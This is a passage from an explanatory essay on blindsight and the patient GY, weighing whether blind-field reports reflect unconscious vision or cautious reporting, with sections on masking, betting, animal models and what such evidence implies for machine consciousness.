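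He also argues that the distinction depends on what the scale of impressions represents. If it represents how long a line looks, an illusion differs from a reluctance to say "long". If it represents how likely it is that the line is long, given all the evidence, he thinks the distinction disappears. Michel and Lau answer that a choice of scale can't decide how the brain works. They would say that, on a scale of likelihood, damaged visual areas can be quite active while the brain treats the likelihood of a stimulus as zero. Their argument seems the better one, although it shows only that their view is coherent.

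Finally, Phillips suggests that we can describe the visual system as making decisions with its own criteria, as long as we keep these separate from the criteria that the person uses. This concedes more than he intends, because if one of the visual system's criteria determines whether the person experiences anything, it functions as a perceptual criterion. He would have to show that no such criterion lies between the signal and the experience.

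Michel and Lau ask what evidence could show a selective loss of awareness. If two conditions produce equal sensitivity and every remaining difference is attributed to the response criterion, awareness could never differ between them. Phillips doesn't go quite that far, since he leaves open whether perceptual criteria exist, but anyone who rules them out by definition also rules out blindsight.

### Why more steps cannot separate the two criteria

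Someone using a four-step scale needs a separate criterion for each of the three borders between steps, so adding steps only moves the problem of overly cautious reporting to fainter experiences. In the study by Mazzi and colleagues, SL reported no experience on 39.5% of trials with stripes, and some of those reports could still reflect a cautious criterion.

SL may have faintly experienced many of these patterns but not counted the experiences as glimpses. Alternatively, the signal on those trials may never have reached the level needed for experience, in which case her rating was correct. Both accounts predict the same percentages at every step.

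Other measurements might help show whether SL has lost detection or only reports it too cautiously. When an illusion changes how something looks, people's confidence usually shifts along with their judgements, whereas a change in rewards can alter their judgements without affecting their confidence. An experimenter could therefore pay SL to report faint experiences and see whether her confidence also changed. If only her ratings changed, that would suggest a shift in her response criterion, though it wouldn't show that she had been having the newly reported glimpses before.

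The order of trials may provide another clue. In healthy people, a stimulus can make the next one look less similar to it, while a decision makes the next decision more similar. Only the effect on appearance depends on where the two stimuli were. If GY's answers to stationary targets influenced each other only when the targets appeared in the same place, the shifts in his criterion would more likely come from his vision than from his willingness to say "yes".

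## Equal performance with unequal reported awareness

Comparing GY's two visual fields is a simpler way to check for caution than modeling his criterion. If he denies seeing things in his blind field because he is generally cautious, or because hours of testing have bored him, he should be just as reluctant to report faint stimuli in his normal field.

Persaud, Davidson and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, made this comparison while scanning GY's brain. He was equally accurate at telling stimuli apart in each field because the experimenters used low-contrast stimuli in the intact field and high-contrast ones in the blind field. According to Michel and Lau (Lau was one of the experimenters), he still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the intact field and only 3% in the blind field.

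GY also bet on his answers. He bet high equally often in both fields, but his high bets picked out his correct answers less well in the blind field. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose he is right on 75% of trials in each field:

| Field | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers | High bets overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Blind | 62% | 54% | 60% |

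A high bet by GY is a good sign that he is right when the stimulus is in his intact field, but a very weak one when it is in his blind field. He seems to have known that he was doing well in his blind field without knowing which trials he had got right.

### What the comparison rules out

Michel and Lau argue that personality, tiredness, motivation or a general strategy can't explain the gap in awareness, because the same man, GY, gave both sets of reports in the same experiment. People who want to avoid false alarms become stricter when their sensitivity is low, which explains such gaps in other cases, but Michel and Lau rule this out for GY because he performed equally well on both sides. The equal number of high bets suggests he was no more afraid of losing money on one side than on the other.

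This is a good argument against general caution, but GY may have been more cautious only in the blind field. On a normal curve, 43% and 3% lie about 1.7 standard deviations apart. If the stimuli were equally detectable in both fields, GY's criterion was stricter by that amount in the blind field. If he needed equally strong evidence in both fields, the blind-field stimuli were less detectable by that amount, even though he could tell them apart equally well. Blank trials could distinguish these explanations, because only a stricter criterion would produce fewer false alarms in the blind field.

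Michel and Lau doubt that anyone would keep two such different standards. They cite experiments in which people with normal vision had trouble using different criteria for different places, and others in which people were slow to change a criterion.

But GY may not have needed two criteria. Suppose that impressions in the blind field are 56% as strong as those in the intact field, and also 56% as noisy. The signal-to-noise ratio is then the same in both fields, and so is accuracy. If d′ is 2 on both sides and 43% of intact-field impressions exceed a single fixed criterion, only 3% of blind-field impressions will exceed it. On this account, people's difficulty in keeping two criteria would help to explain GY's reports. The example doesn't favour Phillips over Michel and Lau, since the single criterion could be a perceptual one. It also doesn't explain the bets. Someone who judged his chances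 by the raw strength of his impressions would have bet high less often on the blind side, unless decades of testing had taught him that he usually does well there.

### Traffic lights and criterion content

Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lit lamp, while someone with visual form agnosia, who cannot recognise shapes, can tell from its colour. Both answer correctly, but the light looks different to each of them.

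In 1968, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "criterion content" for the aspect of their experience that people go by when they answer an experimenter's question. It differs from the criterion, which is how much of that aspect they require before they say yes. Kahneman was writing about masking, where people can detect a target in several ways. Some see a distinct shape with sharp edges, while others notice only that the mask looks dimmer than usual or seems to expand. Both groups may detect the target equally well, but if the experimenter asks whether they saw it, those who noticed only a change in the mask may well say no.

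Phillips thinks GY's denials in the blind field arise in the same way. Michel and Lau object that it is ad hoc to suppose that GY has unacknowledged, less visual experiences just to explain the difference in his reports. They ask for some further difference in what the two kinds of experience allow him to do. Phillips can supply one for the comparison between fields, because GY was at chance with some blurred or gradually appearing patches and could not match luminance across the two fields. These failures are evidence, independent of what GY says about awareness, that his vision differs on the two sides.

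The traffic light example also helps the other side. A colour-blind driver who denies seeing red is telling the truth. If GY's "no" means that he did not experience the feature he was judging, it may also be true, even if he experienced something else. Michel calls overlooking this possibility the "criterion content fallacy". Phillips therefore has to show both that GY had an experience and that this experience guided his answers.

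### Relative blindsight in healthy people

Researchers have tried to produce the same pattern in people without brain damage, partly to find out which brain activity goes with awareness. The usual comparison between seen and unseen stimuli is hard to interpret because people also perform better when they see the stimulus. *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (Lau and Passingham, 2006) reports an experiment with two conditions that had equal accuracy but different reports of awareness. Matching accuracy mattered because, according to a summary by Bownds (2006), when Lau and Passingham compared correct with incorrect trials, they found widespread activity resembling the network that earlier studies had linked to visual consciousness.

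Lau and Passingham briefly showed participants a square or a diamond, followed by a mask that fitted closely around its outline. Accuracy in identifying the shape is high when the mask comes almost at once or after a long delay, and dips in between. They could therefore choose two delays with equal accuracy, 33 and about 100 milliseconds, one on each side of the dip. At the shorter delay, participants less often reported seeing the shape. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight" because awareness was lower but not absent.

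Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and got the same result. They attributed it to criterion content. At the short delay, the target and the mask fuse into one image, and four small black triangles remain visible where the background shows through. People can work out the shape from these triangles. At the long delay they see the shape itself, so it would be unsurprising if they were readier to say "seen".

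To test this, Jannati and Di Lollo gave 22 other students a task with only one useful cue. The target was two columns of dots with one dot missing, and the students said which column had the gap. Accuracy matched at delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and at 56 and 112 milliseconds, and reports of seeing were also about the same within each pair. In a third experiment, with 11 students, they changed the instruction from pressing a button if you "actually saw" the target to pressing it if you "think that you saw" it. Reports of seeing rose considerably, but accuracy did not change significantly.

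The second experiment is good evidence for their explanation, but it used a different task and a fairly small group, so it could have missed a weak effect. Peters and colleagues say that two later studies found relative blindsight again with stimuli whose criterion content was better matched. They also say that the effect is small and that Lau's laboratory has stopped pursuing it with this method.

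Tasha Balsdon and Paul Azzopardi raised a separate objection in 2015. They had people rate their confidence from 1 to 4 and found that the effect disappeared if every rating above 1 counted as "seen". Peters and colleagues answer with an analogy about body weight. If Americans are heavier on average than people in Hong Kong, the two places will have different shares of "overweight" people when the cutoff is 200 pounds. When the cutoff is 50 pounds, nearly everyone in both places will be overweight and the difference will vanish. Peters and colleagues are right that an extreme cutoff can hide a real difference, but the analogy doesn't show whether the difference in the experiment was in what people saw or in how readily they said they saw it.

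This work is relevant to GY because it shows how criterion content can lower reports of awareness while accuracy stays the same, but nobody has shown that it can lower them from 43% to 3%.

### Betting on the answers

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) had already used bets as the measure of awareness in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*. They found that GY was correct on 70% of detection trials but bet optimally on only 48%.

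We can't tell from that figure whether he lacked knowledge or disliked risk. If he bet high after 48% of both his correct and his wrong answers, his bets showed no knowledge of which answers were right. If he bet high after 48% of his correct answers but only 10% of his wrong ones, he knew a good deal about which were right but was reluctant to risk money. The payoffs add to the doubt because they made a high bet the best choice on every trial.

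In the 2011 experiment, too, the best policy was always to bet on one's own answer, which required no insight. But the comparison between fields answers much of the objection. GY was equally accurate and equally willing to bet in both fields, so neither factor can explain why his bets matched his correct answers more closely in the intact field. Michel and Lau are right that he was worse at judging individual answers in the blind field.

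It is less clear that GY bet poorly because he was unaware of the stimuli. Healthy people also judge their answers less well than they could, and Phillips lists several explanations that Lau himself has proposed with Brian Maniscalco. An unconscious process may contribute to the answer, information may fade or pick up noise between the answer and the bet, or the standard for a high bet may vary. Only the first of these requires unconscious perception. A varying standard is especially plausible in GY, whose criterion for stationary targets already seems unsteady. His blind-field bets also appear to have been somewhat better than chance, which is a problem for anyone who treats good betting as a sign of awareness and thinks he had none.

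### Choosing the place without the target

In a 2008 exclusion experiment, Persaud and Cowey also tried to avoid asking about experience. A square patch of stripes appeared in the upper or lower quarter of one visual field. In some trials GY had to choose the quarter that contained the patch, and in others the quarter that did not. In his intact field, he got better at both tasks as the contrast rose. In his blind field, he made more mistakes at higher contrast when he had to avoid the patch. At high contrast he chose its location 64% of the time when told to choose it and 62% when told to avoid it.

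On these figures, his performance on the reversed task was worse than chance, with only 38% correct, although Derrien and colleagues describe it as chance. The stripes were influencing his choice in the wrong direction. Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information could not have been conscious.

Phillips replies that the task still involves a criterion. GY may have picked whichever quarter made the stronger impression and switched to the other only if he was sure he had seen the target. If his standard for "seen" was very strict, he would hardly ever have switched. The results fit this explanation well. If he was nearly always right about the location when he saw the target, a drop from 64% to 62% means that he switched on about 2% of trials. That is close to the 3% on which he reported awareness in the 2011 experiment, although the stimuli differed and the two-point drop could easily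 be chance.

It is still an odd way to follow the instruction, because someone with even a faint conscious hint that the target is in the upper quarter should choose the lower one, whether or not he would call the hint "seeing". Phillips has to assume that GY ignored the instruction whenever the hint was weak, and nobody has tested that assumption.

The unconscious-vision view also does not explain why GY could use the information to choose a place but not to avoid one. He made these choices slowly and deliberately, so the information was available for voluntary action. A helpful follow-up would have GY name the likelier quarter first and then press the key for the other. If he succeeded, his original failure came from how he approached the task and is weak evidence about his awareness.

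### Whether matching removes too much

All of these comparisons assume that researchers should hold performance fixed when they study awareness. Michel and Lau argue that, as a general rule, researchers should control for signal strength, by which they mean how well a person can discriminate a stimulus, regardless of its physical intensity. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to consciousness effects that come from a stronger signal.

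In his January 2026 blog post *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel objects that signal strength may be part of consciousness. Michel and Lau accept that it would be absurd to study the effects of height while holding bone length fixed, because taller people just are people with longer bones. They think consciousness is different because, in blindsight, it can vary while signal strength stays the same. But height can also vary while bone length stays the same. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning, before the tissue in the spine compresses. A researcher who compared how the same people play basketball in the morning and at night would be holding bone length fixed, but would miss nearly all of height's effect on the game.

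Schwitzgebel's serious example is global workspace theory, which says a mental representation is conscious if it is widely available for uses such as speech, memory and planning. If telling stimuli apart is one of those uses, then experiments that match performance at this task also match part of consciousness. He adds that using such experiments as evidence against the theory would be circular, because the method is safe only if the theory is false.

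Michel and Lau both replied in the comments. Michel argued that the separations are large, running from very weak performance with consciousness to very strong performance without it, unlike the extra centimetre of height people have in the morning. He also pointed out that everyone would reject an experiment that made vision "unconscious" by giving people glasses that blurred almost everything out. He argued that anyone who wants to control for signal strength in that case but not in others needs a principle for distinguishing them. Lau also stressed the size of the gap in blindsight. Schwitzgebel suggested that blindsight patients might discriminate by an unusual route, like people held up by plastic frames, even if discriminability is part of consciousness in everyone else. Lau answered that the field is looking for what consciousness requires in general, and that a jellyfish has height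 without bones. Schwitzgebel called this fair and said their views were similar, but he still thought the original argument was too quick.

Michel is right to ask for a principle, but the appeal to large separations will not persuade Phillips, because it assumes that people with blindsight discriminate well without awareness.

Schwitzgebel's worry weakens GY's result less than one might expect. Removing part of what you are trying to measure makes a difference harder to find, yet a difference of 40 percentage points in GY's reported awareness remained. The worry matters more for what that difference consists of. The scans showed more prefrontal and parietal activity for stimuli in the intact field, even though those stimuli had lower contrast. If discriminability is part of consciousness, this activity may relate only to some other part. The researchers suggest it may reflect GY's better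 judgement of his own answers, and Phillips thinks it could come from thinking about an experience afterwards.

### What each side still has to explain

Phillips must explain why GY's caution affected his reports of awareness but not his bets. He can say that "Were you aware of it?" and "Are you probably right?" are different questions, and that GY had good grounds for confidence about the second. That is plausible for the comparison between fields. But Michel and Lau have better evidence from within the blind field, where changes in contrast, speed or the fineness of a pattern altered GY's awareness without matching changes in his accuracy. In some experiments, only the position of the stimulus changed. It is hard to see why an experience would be visual enough to report in one position but not in another.

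Michel and Lau admit that matching discrimination performance alone is "arguably not enough". Two stimuli can be easy to tell apart but hard to detect, and GY may have denied awareness in the blind field because he could barely detect stimuli there. They say Phillips cannot use this explanation, because he attributes GY's poor detection of stationary targets to an unsteady criterion and so must hold that the signal was detectable. But the explanation also makes their own result less striking, since if GY detected stimuli less well in the blind field, his vision was not equal in the two fields. They would also have to explain what GY's confidence was based on, since he bet high as often on stimuli he denied being aware of as on those he often reported.

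An experiment that matched both detection and discrimination would be more informative, provided GY also bet on each answer under payoffs that rewarded low bets on likely mistakes. If his bets then tracked his accuracy equally well in both fields but his awareness reports still differed, the difference would seem to lie in how he described his vision. If his bets still tracked his accuracy less well in the blind field, Phillips would need to show that noise or shifts in his standard were large enough to explain the gap.

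## Inferring consciousness from performance in people, animals and machines

The argument over GY matters outside blindsight because we usually judge what other people are aware of by what they can do. If a passenger says that the traffic light has turned green, the driver assumes that the passenger saw it. Stated generally, the assumption is that anyone who voluntarily discriminates a stimulus is aware of it. Blindsight is the best-known argument against this rule:

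1. GY voluntarily reports which way a slow spot is moving, and he is right far more often than chance.
2. GY is not aware of the spot.
3. Therefore, a person can voluntarily discriminate a stimulus without being aware of it.

A single exception is enough to refute a rule about everyone, so it doesn't matter that GY is unusual. But if GY had a faint experience of the spot, he is not an exception, and his case does not refute the rule. His experience would not prove the rule either, because other people could still be exceptions.

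Even a sound counterexample would show less than some researchers have claimed. Performance could be strong evidence of awareness in most people and still mislead us about a few with brain damage, just as smoke from a kitchen window is a good reason to call the fire brigade even though smoke machines make smoke without fire. Weiskrantz therefore goes too far when he says, as quoted by Phillips, that we can draw no conclusions about awareness just from how well someone performs.

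The rule also has a weak version, which requires only that the person is aware of something about the stimulus, and a strong version, which requires awareness of the feature they report. GY's choices between red and blue seem to have depended on how strongly each patch stood out. If he felt that difference, his case fits the weak version but not the strong one, because he named colours without experiencing them. Someone could defend the strong version by saying that GY was discriminating salience and not colour, which seems reasonable in his case. But the example shows how a defender of unconscious vision could accept that GY felt something and still have a counterexample to the strong version.

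Researchers also use blindsight to decide which measures of consciousness to trust. According to Phillips, Anil Seth and colleagues, in a 2008 review, rejected the idea that people show awareness of a feature by discriminating it, because this would imply that blindsight patients see consciously. Rejecting a measure for that reason assumes that blindsight is unconscious, which is disputed.

Other neurological conditions might supply the counterexample. People with amnesia can respond faster to words they don't remember reading, and some people who cannot recognise faces still react differently to familiar ones. Weiskrantz expected such splits between performance and awareness in every cognitive neurological condition. Phillips replies that a model with one memory system fits the data from both healthy people and people with amnesia, and that damage to a single simulated system can reproduce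 the results with faces. These models can account for the results without a separate unconscious system, but they don't show that the single system is conscious.

### What theories of consciousness could lose

Several theories of consciousness use blindsight as evidence, some more than others. Victor Lamme argued in 2001 that visual awareness depends on signals that return to V1 from later visual areas. Blindsight seemed to support him, since patients without V1 could still process visual information but reported no sight. If those patients have weak experiences, they would be evidence against the theory, because they would be conscious without any V1 for the signals to return to. The patients GN and FB already pose this problem, whatever GY experienced, since they said they saw stimuli in parts of the visual field where they had no V1.

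Awareness could still depend on signals passing back and forth among visual areas in general, and evidence from masking supports this broader theory. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* describes recordings from single neurons in monkeys in which a mask cut short the later response to a stimulus but left the first wave of signals largely intact. This suggests that the later activity matters for awareness, but not that any of it has to reach V1.

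Supporters of global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to wide availability, also draw on masking. They have cited blindsight to show that a whole stream of processing can run outside consciousness, but they can make the same point with masked words that people cannot report. The brain may still process the meaning of these words and even begin to prepare a response. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, note that people perceive a masked stimulus only if the mask comes more than about 50 milliseconds later. They varied this delay in small steps and looked for brain responses that changed as abruptly as people's reports did.

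With a strong enough mask, people can neither report the stimulus nor identify it by guessing, so caution is a less likely explanation for their denials. But people also perform much better when they see the stimulus, so awareness is confounded with performance, which is why Lau and Passingham matched accuracy. Blindsight seemed to avoid this problem because patients appeared to perform well without awareness.

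Higher-order theories would probably be weakened the most if blindsight turned out to be weak conscious vision. On these theories, a perception becomes conscious only when some further process in the brain represents or monitors it, and many supporters place that process in the prefrontal cortex. Someone could therefore perceive well but be unaware of it because the monitoring had failed, which is how supporters interpret blindsight. Relative blindsight in healthy people is similar, but the effect is small. Evidence from damage to the front of the brain also gives these theories little support. Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, say that researchers have found activity there that accompanies conscious vision, but no evidence that damaging or silencing these areas substantially impairs it.

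None of this refutes higher-order theories, because perception and monitoring might nearly always succeed or fail together. Michel thinks the consequences would be greater if unconscious perception didn't exist at all, since most theories try to explain how it differs from conscious perception. Theorists could instead compare conscious perception with simpler kinds of unconscious processing. For example, cells in V1 may carry information about the shadows of blood vessels in the eye, which we hardly ever see. But a theory that distinguishes seeing from that kind of processing explains less than its supporters had hoped.

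### What consciousness is for

If TN could avoid the boxes in the corridor without being aware of them, why would anyone need awareness to get around? Some writers have wondered whether consciousness is a by-product of evolution that serves no purpose.

Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel propose a less drastic answer, that conscious vision is too slow to guide rapid movements. Phillips describes their evidence in *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*. It includes the finding that a rectangle that appears 200 milliseconds after two aligned lines can make the lines look misaligned. Fleming and Michel conclude from such effects that conscious perception generally takes at least 350 milliseconds, and that unconscious vision must guide quicker actions.

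Phillips replies that an experience could begin early and then change. In some masking experiments, people discriminated the target better when they answered quickly than when they took their time, as if they had the information briefly and then lost it. Fleming and Michel could say that the quick answers were unconscious. But they could not use blindsight to show that unconscious vision can guide action, since Phillips disputes that blindsight is unconscious. If he is right, guiding action may be one of the main things consciousness does.

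### Healthy people who say they noticed nothing

People without brain damage also deny seeing things in plain view. In one experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a film failed to notice a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many take it to mean that people see nothing of what they fail to notice.

Nartker and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested that interpretation in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. The researchers then asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and 107 of 374 said no. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6%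 of those 107 chose correctly.

Each participant could do only one such trial, because after that they would expect a surprise. The researchers therefore pooled everyone's answers and analysed them as if they came from one person. In three of the experiments, they showed some participants no extra object, to measure how cautious people were about saying "yes". The last column gives this measure, called the criterion, for all participants in those experiments.

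| Unexpected object | Denied noticing it | Sensitivity (d′) among those who denied it | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red line, 0.2 seconds | 28.6% | Side: 0.51 | Not measured |
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% | Colour: 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Red line, 0.2 seconds, with confidence ratings | 30.9% | Side: 0.34 among the 204 who were highly confident | Not measured |
| Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour: 0.82; shape: 0.21; side: no clear effect | 0.85 |
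| Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29.0% | Colour: 0.12; shape: 0.23; side: no clear effect | 0.45 |

In every experiment that measured caution, people were cautious about saying they had noticed something, though much less so than GY. In the last experiment, 71% of those who were shown the display with the extra shape said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those shown the display without it. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, those figures would be about 84% and 16%. A good part of the "blindness" in that experiment may therefore come from people's caution in answering.

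However, little information remained. A d′ of 0.12 for colour means about 52% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. The larger value for colour in the fourth experiment is less reliable, because the extra shape had the same colours as the squares people were watching or ignoring, and they may have guessed the colour they thought they would have missed. The results also describe groups, not individuals, so some of the people who denied noticing the red line may have seen it while others saw nothing at all. If 27% of them knew where it was and the rest guessed, the group would score 63.6%.

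Nartker and colleagues accept that unconscious information could have guided the answers. They prefer the conscious interpretation because they treat explicit, voluntary judgements as evidence of awareness unless there is a good reason not to. That is a sensible starting point for healthy people, but blindsight calls it into question. The experiments show convincingly that "I didn't notice anything" is a poor measure of what people can report. They cannot prove that successful reports require awareness, because Nartker and colleagues already assume this when they interpret the results.

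### Whether betting can reveal unconscious perception

If people can discriminate a stimulus without awareness, they should be able to judge it correctly while feeling as if they were judging a blank screen. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) looked for this in the betting experiment with masked striped patches. In their informal survey, 94% of respondents said they believed in subliminal perception, but 64% did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated it.

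The nine participants' bets beat chance whenever their tilt judgements did, but the bets were slightly less accurate. When participants judged the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the interval with the patch only about 69% of the time. This gap need not reflect a lack of awareness, because a computer model with full access to its own evidence showed the same gap. The model could judge the tilt from the interval with the patch alone, but to bet, it had to compare two noisy intervals. A control study in which people chose the interval that looked more visible gave much the same result as the bets.

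Michel's example of the greyish blob was a reply to this experiment, since someone who saw only a blob could still bet on the right interval. Peters and Lau had considered this and argued that if people were only detecting a patch, they should bet more often on a stronger patch even when they got its tilt wrong, which didn't happen. Michel answers that a stronger patch also produces fewer wrong answers, so the two effects might cancel out. This reply works if Peters and Lau counted bets on wrong answers as a share of all trials. But they report a steady rate of about 50%, which suggests they counted them as a share of wrong answers, and that share need not fall when wrong answers become rarer.

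Michel has the same worry about "brief glimpses" on the PAS, and thinks confidence ratings avoid the problem better, though not completely. Visibility ratings tend to rise with contrast even when the answer is wrong, whereas confidence tracks whether the answer is right.

Michel suggests first measuring how closely people's bets follow their answers when they can see the stimulus normally, then looking for conditions in which the bets fall well below that standard. Researchers would then not have to show that bets are exactly at chance, which is as hard as showing that a coin is perfectly fair. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* describes a related experiment in which volunteers judged which way two lines were out of alignment. When the flashes lasted about a thousandth of a second, the volunteers showed signs of judging the offset without awareness. A model with imperfect access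 to its own information fitted their behaviour slightly better than an ideal one, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence of unconscious perception.

Studies of healthy people have therefore not yet provided a clear case of unconscious perception to replace GY's. Michel may be right that the usual methods would miss unconscious perception if it occurred, but that is not evidence that it does occur.

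### Monkeys that touched the "blank" square

Animals cannot describe their experience, so researchers have to design tasks that test for awareness. In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig did this with monkeys that had lost V1 on one side. The philosopher Allen-Hermanson describes their two tasks in *Blindsight in monkeys, lost and (perhaps) found*. In the first, a light flashed in one of the four corners of a touch screen, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. Monkeys with V1 damage succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when the light appeared in their blind field.

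The second task included trials with no flash, on which the monkeys had to touch a large white square in their intact field. When a light flashed in the blind field, the monkeys with V1 damage touched the white square, as if nothing had appeared. Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys had blindsight rather than degraded vision. Yoshida and Isa add that people with blindsight later showed a similar pattern on the same task. This similarity makes the monkeys a better model of the patients, but it doesn't settle what either group experienced.

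The white square works much like a "not seen" key. The monkey must classify each trial as either a light or a blank, and cannot answer "something, but not like the other lights". If it learned the task mainly from clear flashes in its intact field, a faint and strange impression might seem closer to a blank. A monkey with vision like that of patients P6 and P7, whose awareness showed up only on a graded scale, would look completely unaware in Cowey and Stoerig's task.

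Rewards can also lead a monkey to choose "blank" when it has useful information about a light. Suppose a faint impression leaves the monkey 50% sure that a light appeared, and it can locate real lights nine times out of ten. Touching the most likely place would earn a reward 45% of the time, while touching the white square for "blank" would earn one 50% of the time. The monkey does better by choosing "blank", and its choice doesn't show whether the information was conscious. In Cowey and Stoerig's earliest experiments, most lights appeared in the intact field, which would have made "blank" an even better choice after a faint impression on the other side.

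Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, object that the two tasks may differ in which stimuli reach consciousness. As Allen-Hermanson explains their argument, the second task has a more complicated rule, so it demands more working memory. The monkeys might therefore have focused on the intact side and failed to notice lights in the blind field that they had seen consciously in the first task. Yoshida and Isa point out that the white square might have attracted the monkeys, since animals with this damage tend to look first at whatever stands out in the intact field.

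Allen-Hermanson accepts that the original experiments don't prove blindsight, but doubts Kelly and Mole's explanation because V1 is an unlikely place for a problem with working memory. Allen-Hermanson also finds it odd that the monkeys stopped touching the light in the second task, even if they had blindsight. Touching it still earned a reward, and they had already shown that they could find it without awareness. The proposed remedy is to have the monkey give both responses to the same stimulus. Yoshida and Isa solved part of the problem by using identical spots in both tasks, but they say that direct evidence about the monkeys' confidence would require asking them to judge their own answers. Offering several levels of confidence would give the monkeys something closer to a graded scale.

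Some philosophers hope to use blindsight to decide which other animals are conscious. Allen-Hermanson suggests that an animal whose visual system is built and behaves like a blindsight patient's probably has no visual experience, and that some species might be "naturally blindsighted". This argument depends heavily on the view that blindsight is unconscious vision. If GY has weak conscious vision, the same resemblance would be a reason to think the animal has some experience too.

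### A mouse model

Bhatla and colleagues have extended this approach to mice, which allow more precise experiments on the brain. They trained mice to run towards targets in a virtual environment. When targets appeared in the centre and on one side, only the side target earned a reward. The central target earned one only when it appeared alone, so running to it served as a report that there was no target at the side.

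After the researchers removed the left V1, the mice mostly ran to the centre even when there was a target on the right. But when the right target appeared alone, they ran right more often than when there was no target. By the researchers' criteria, 14 of 16 mice behaved as if blind on the right, and 8 of those 14 showed behaviour like blindsight. To check whether the right target had just become less noticeable, the researchers made it fainter for mice with intact brains. These mice also ran to the centre when both targets were present but, unlike the injured mice, they could not tell a lone faint target from an empty screen.

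This usefully controls for uniformly dimmer vision, but not for the stranger damage that Phillips proposes. Vision damaged in that way could be odd enough for a mouse to prefer a clear central target, yet good enough to guide it when that target is gone. Bhatla and colleagues sensibly call the animals' conscious vision "putative", since nobody can observe it directly.

The interpretation matters because the researchers then used the model to look for brain areas that support consciousness. When they temporarily suppressed the hippocampus, an area best known for memory and navigation, the mice again behaved as if they had blindsight. The researchers propose that the hippocampus supports conscious vision, and that people with long-standing damage to it can still see because other areas have taken over. But the task also required the mice to navigate, so suppressing the hippocampus might have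 changed how they chose where to run. If a mouse can choose the centre despite seeing something at the side, the finding is about choices between targets and not about consciousness.

### Why the evidence says little about machines

Researchers would like a test of consciousness that works beyond people and other animals. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, say such a test could help with infants, patients, lab-grown brain tissue and AI. They also cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, so researchers are unlikely to be able to derive a test from an agreed theory. Researchers would have to check the test against cases where they already know whether consciousness is present, and blindsight is risky to use as a known case of unawareness.

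In 2026, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) says they make three main arguments: intelligence is different from consciousness, the idea that the right computations are enough for consciousness has problems, and some theories hold that consciousness depends on what a system is made of. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth develops the related view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

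In his reply of 1 December 2026, Fleming objects that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything a psychologist could measure in an AI system counts as intelligence. No experiment on what the system does could then be evidence that it is conscious. He would rather look for the functions that research on people has linked to consciousness, such as making information widely available and judging one's own mental states. He and Nick Shea also ask why consciousness should depend on biological detail if planning and imagination might not.

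Fleming's objection to the definition is fair. His alternative depends on how well researchers have identified the functions that go with consciousness in people. He relies on research that compares conscious with unconscious processing, and blindsight has been one of the most influential examples, although he doesn't use it as evidence and it isn't used that way in the passages he quotes from the *Nature* article. If GY's blind-field vision was weakly conscious, his poor bets would show that someone can be conscious of a stimulus and judge their own answers badly. A machine's failure at the same kind of judgement would then be weaker evidence that it lacked consciousness.

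Findings from blindsight are hard to apply to machines. A person with blindsight is conscious, has ordinary sight in part of the visual field, and has an injury to a known pathway. Researchers can therefore study what changes when V1 is missing and most of the brain stays the same. An AI system has no V1 to lose and no ordinary sight for comparison. If GY was unaware of the stimuli, human brains can discriminate some stimuli without consciousness, but it doesn't follow that a differently built system does everything without consciousness. If he was aware of them, voluntary discrimination may always come with awareness in people, but that could be specific to human brains.

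High performance doesn't settle whether a machine is conscious. Fleming agrees with Seth, Block and Tononi that fluent language tempts people to attribute a mind to chatbots, but that people aren't tempted to attribute one to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is extremely good at a difficult task, so the temptation evidently comes from something other than ability. Ability doesn't count against consciousness either, since people often do well at things they are fully aware of. The rule that blindsight challenges also concerns voluntary discrimination. Before applying it to a machine, one would have to show that the machine does anything voluntarily, which may be as hard as showing that it is conscious.

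A language model could also fill in a graded scale such as the PAS, but its ratings would be harder to interpret than a patient's. GR's use of "clear" for images in the blind field is informative partly because she also used the word in her intact field, where nobody doubts that she could see. We don't know of any part of a language model that is conscious, so we can't check what its ratings mean in the same way.

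Language models also learn from text in which people describe glimpses, blurs and vague feelings, so they can use such words convincingly whether or not they have experiences. Because developers can train a model to claim experience more or less readily, much as an experimenter can change how readily a patient says "yes", a model's denial of experience is no more informative than a claim.

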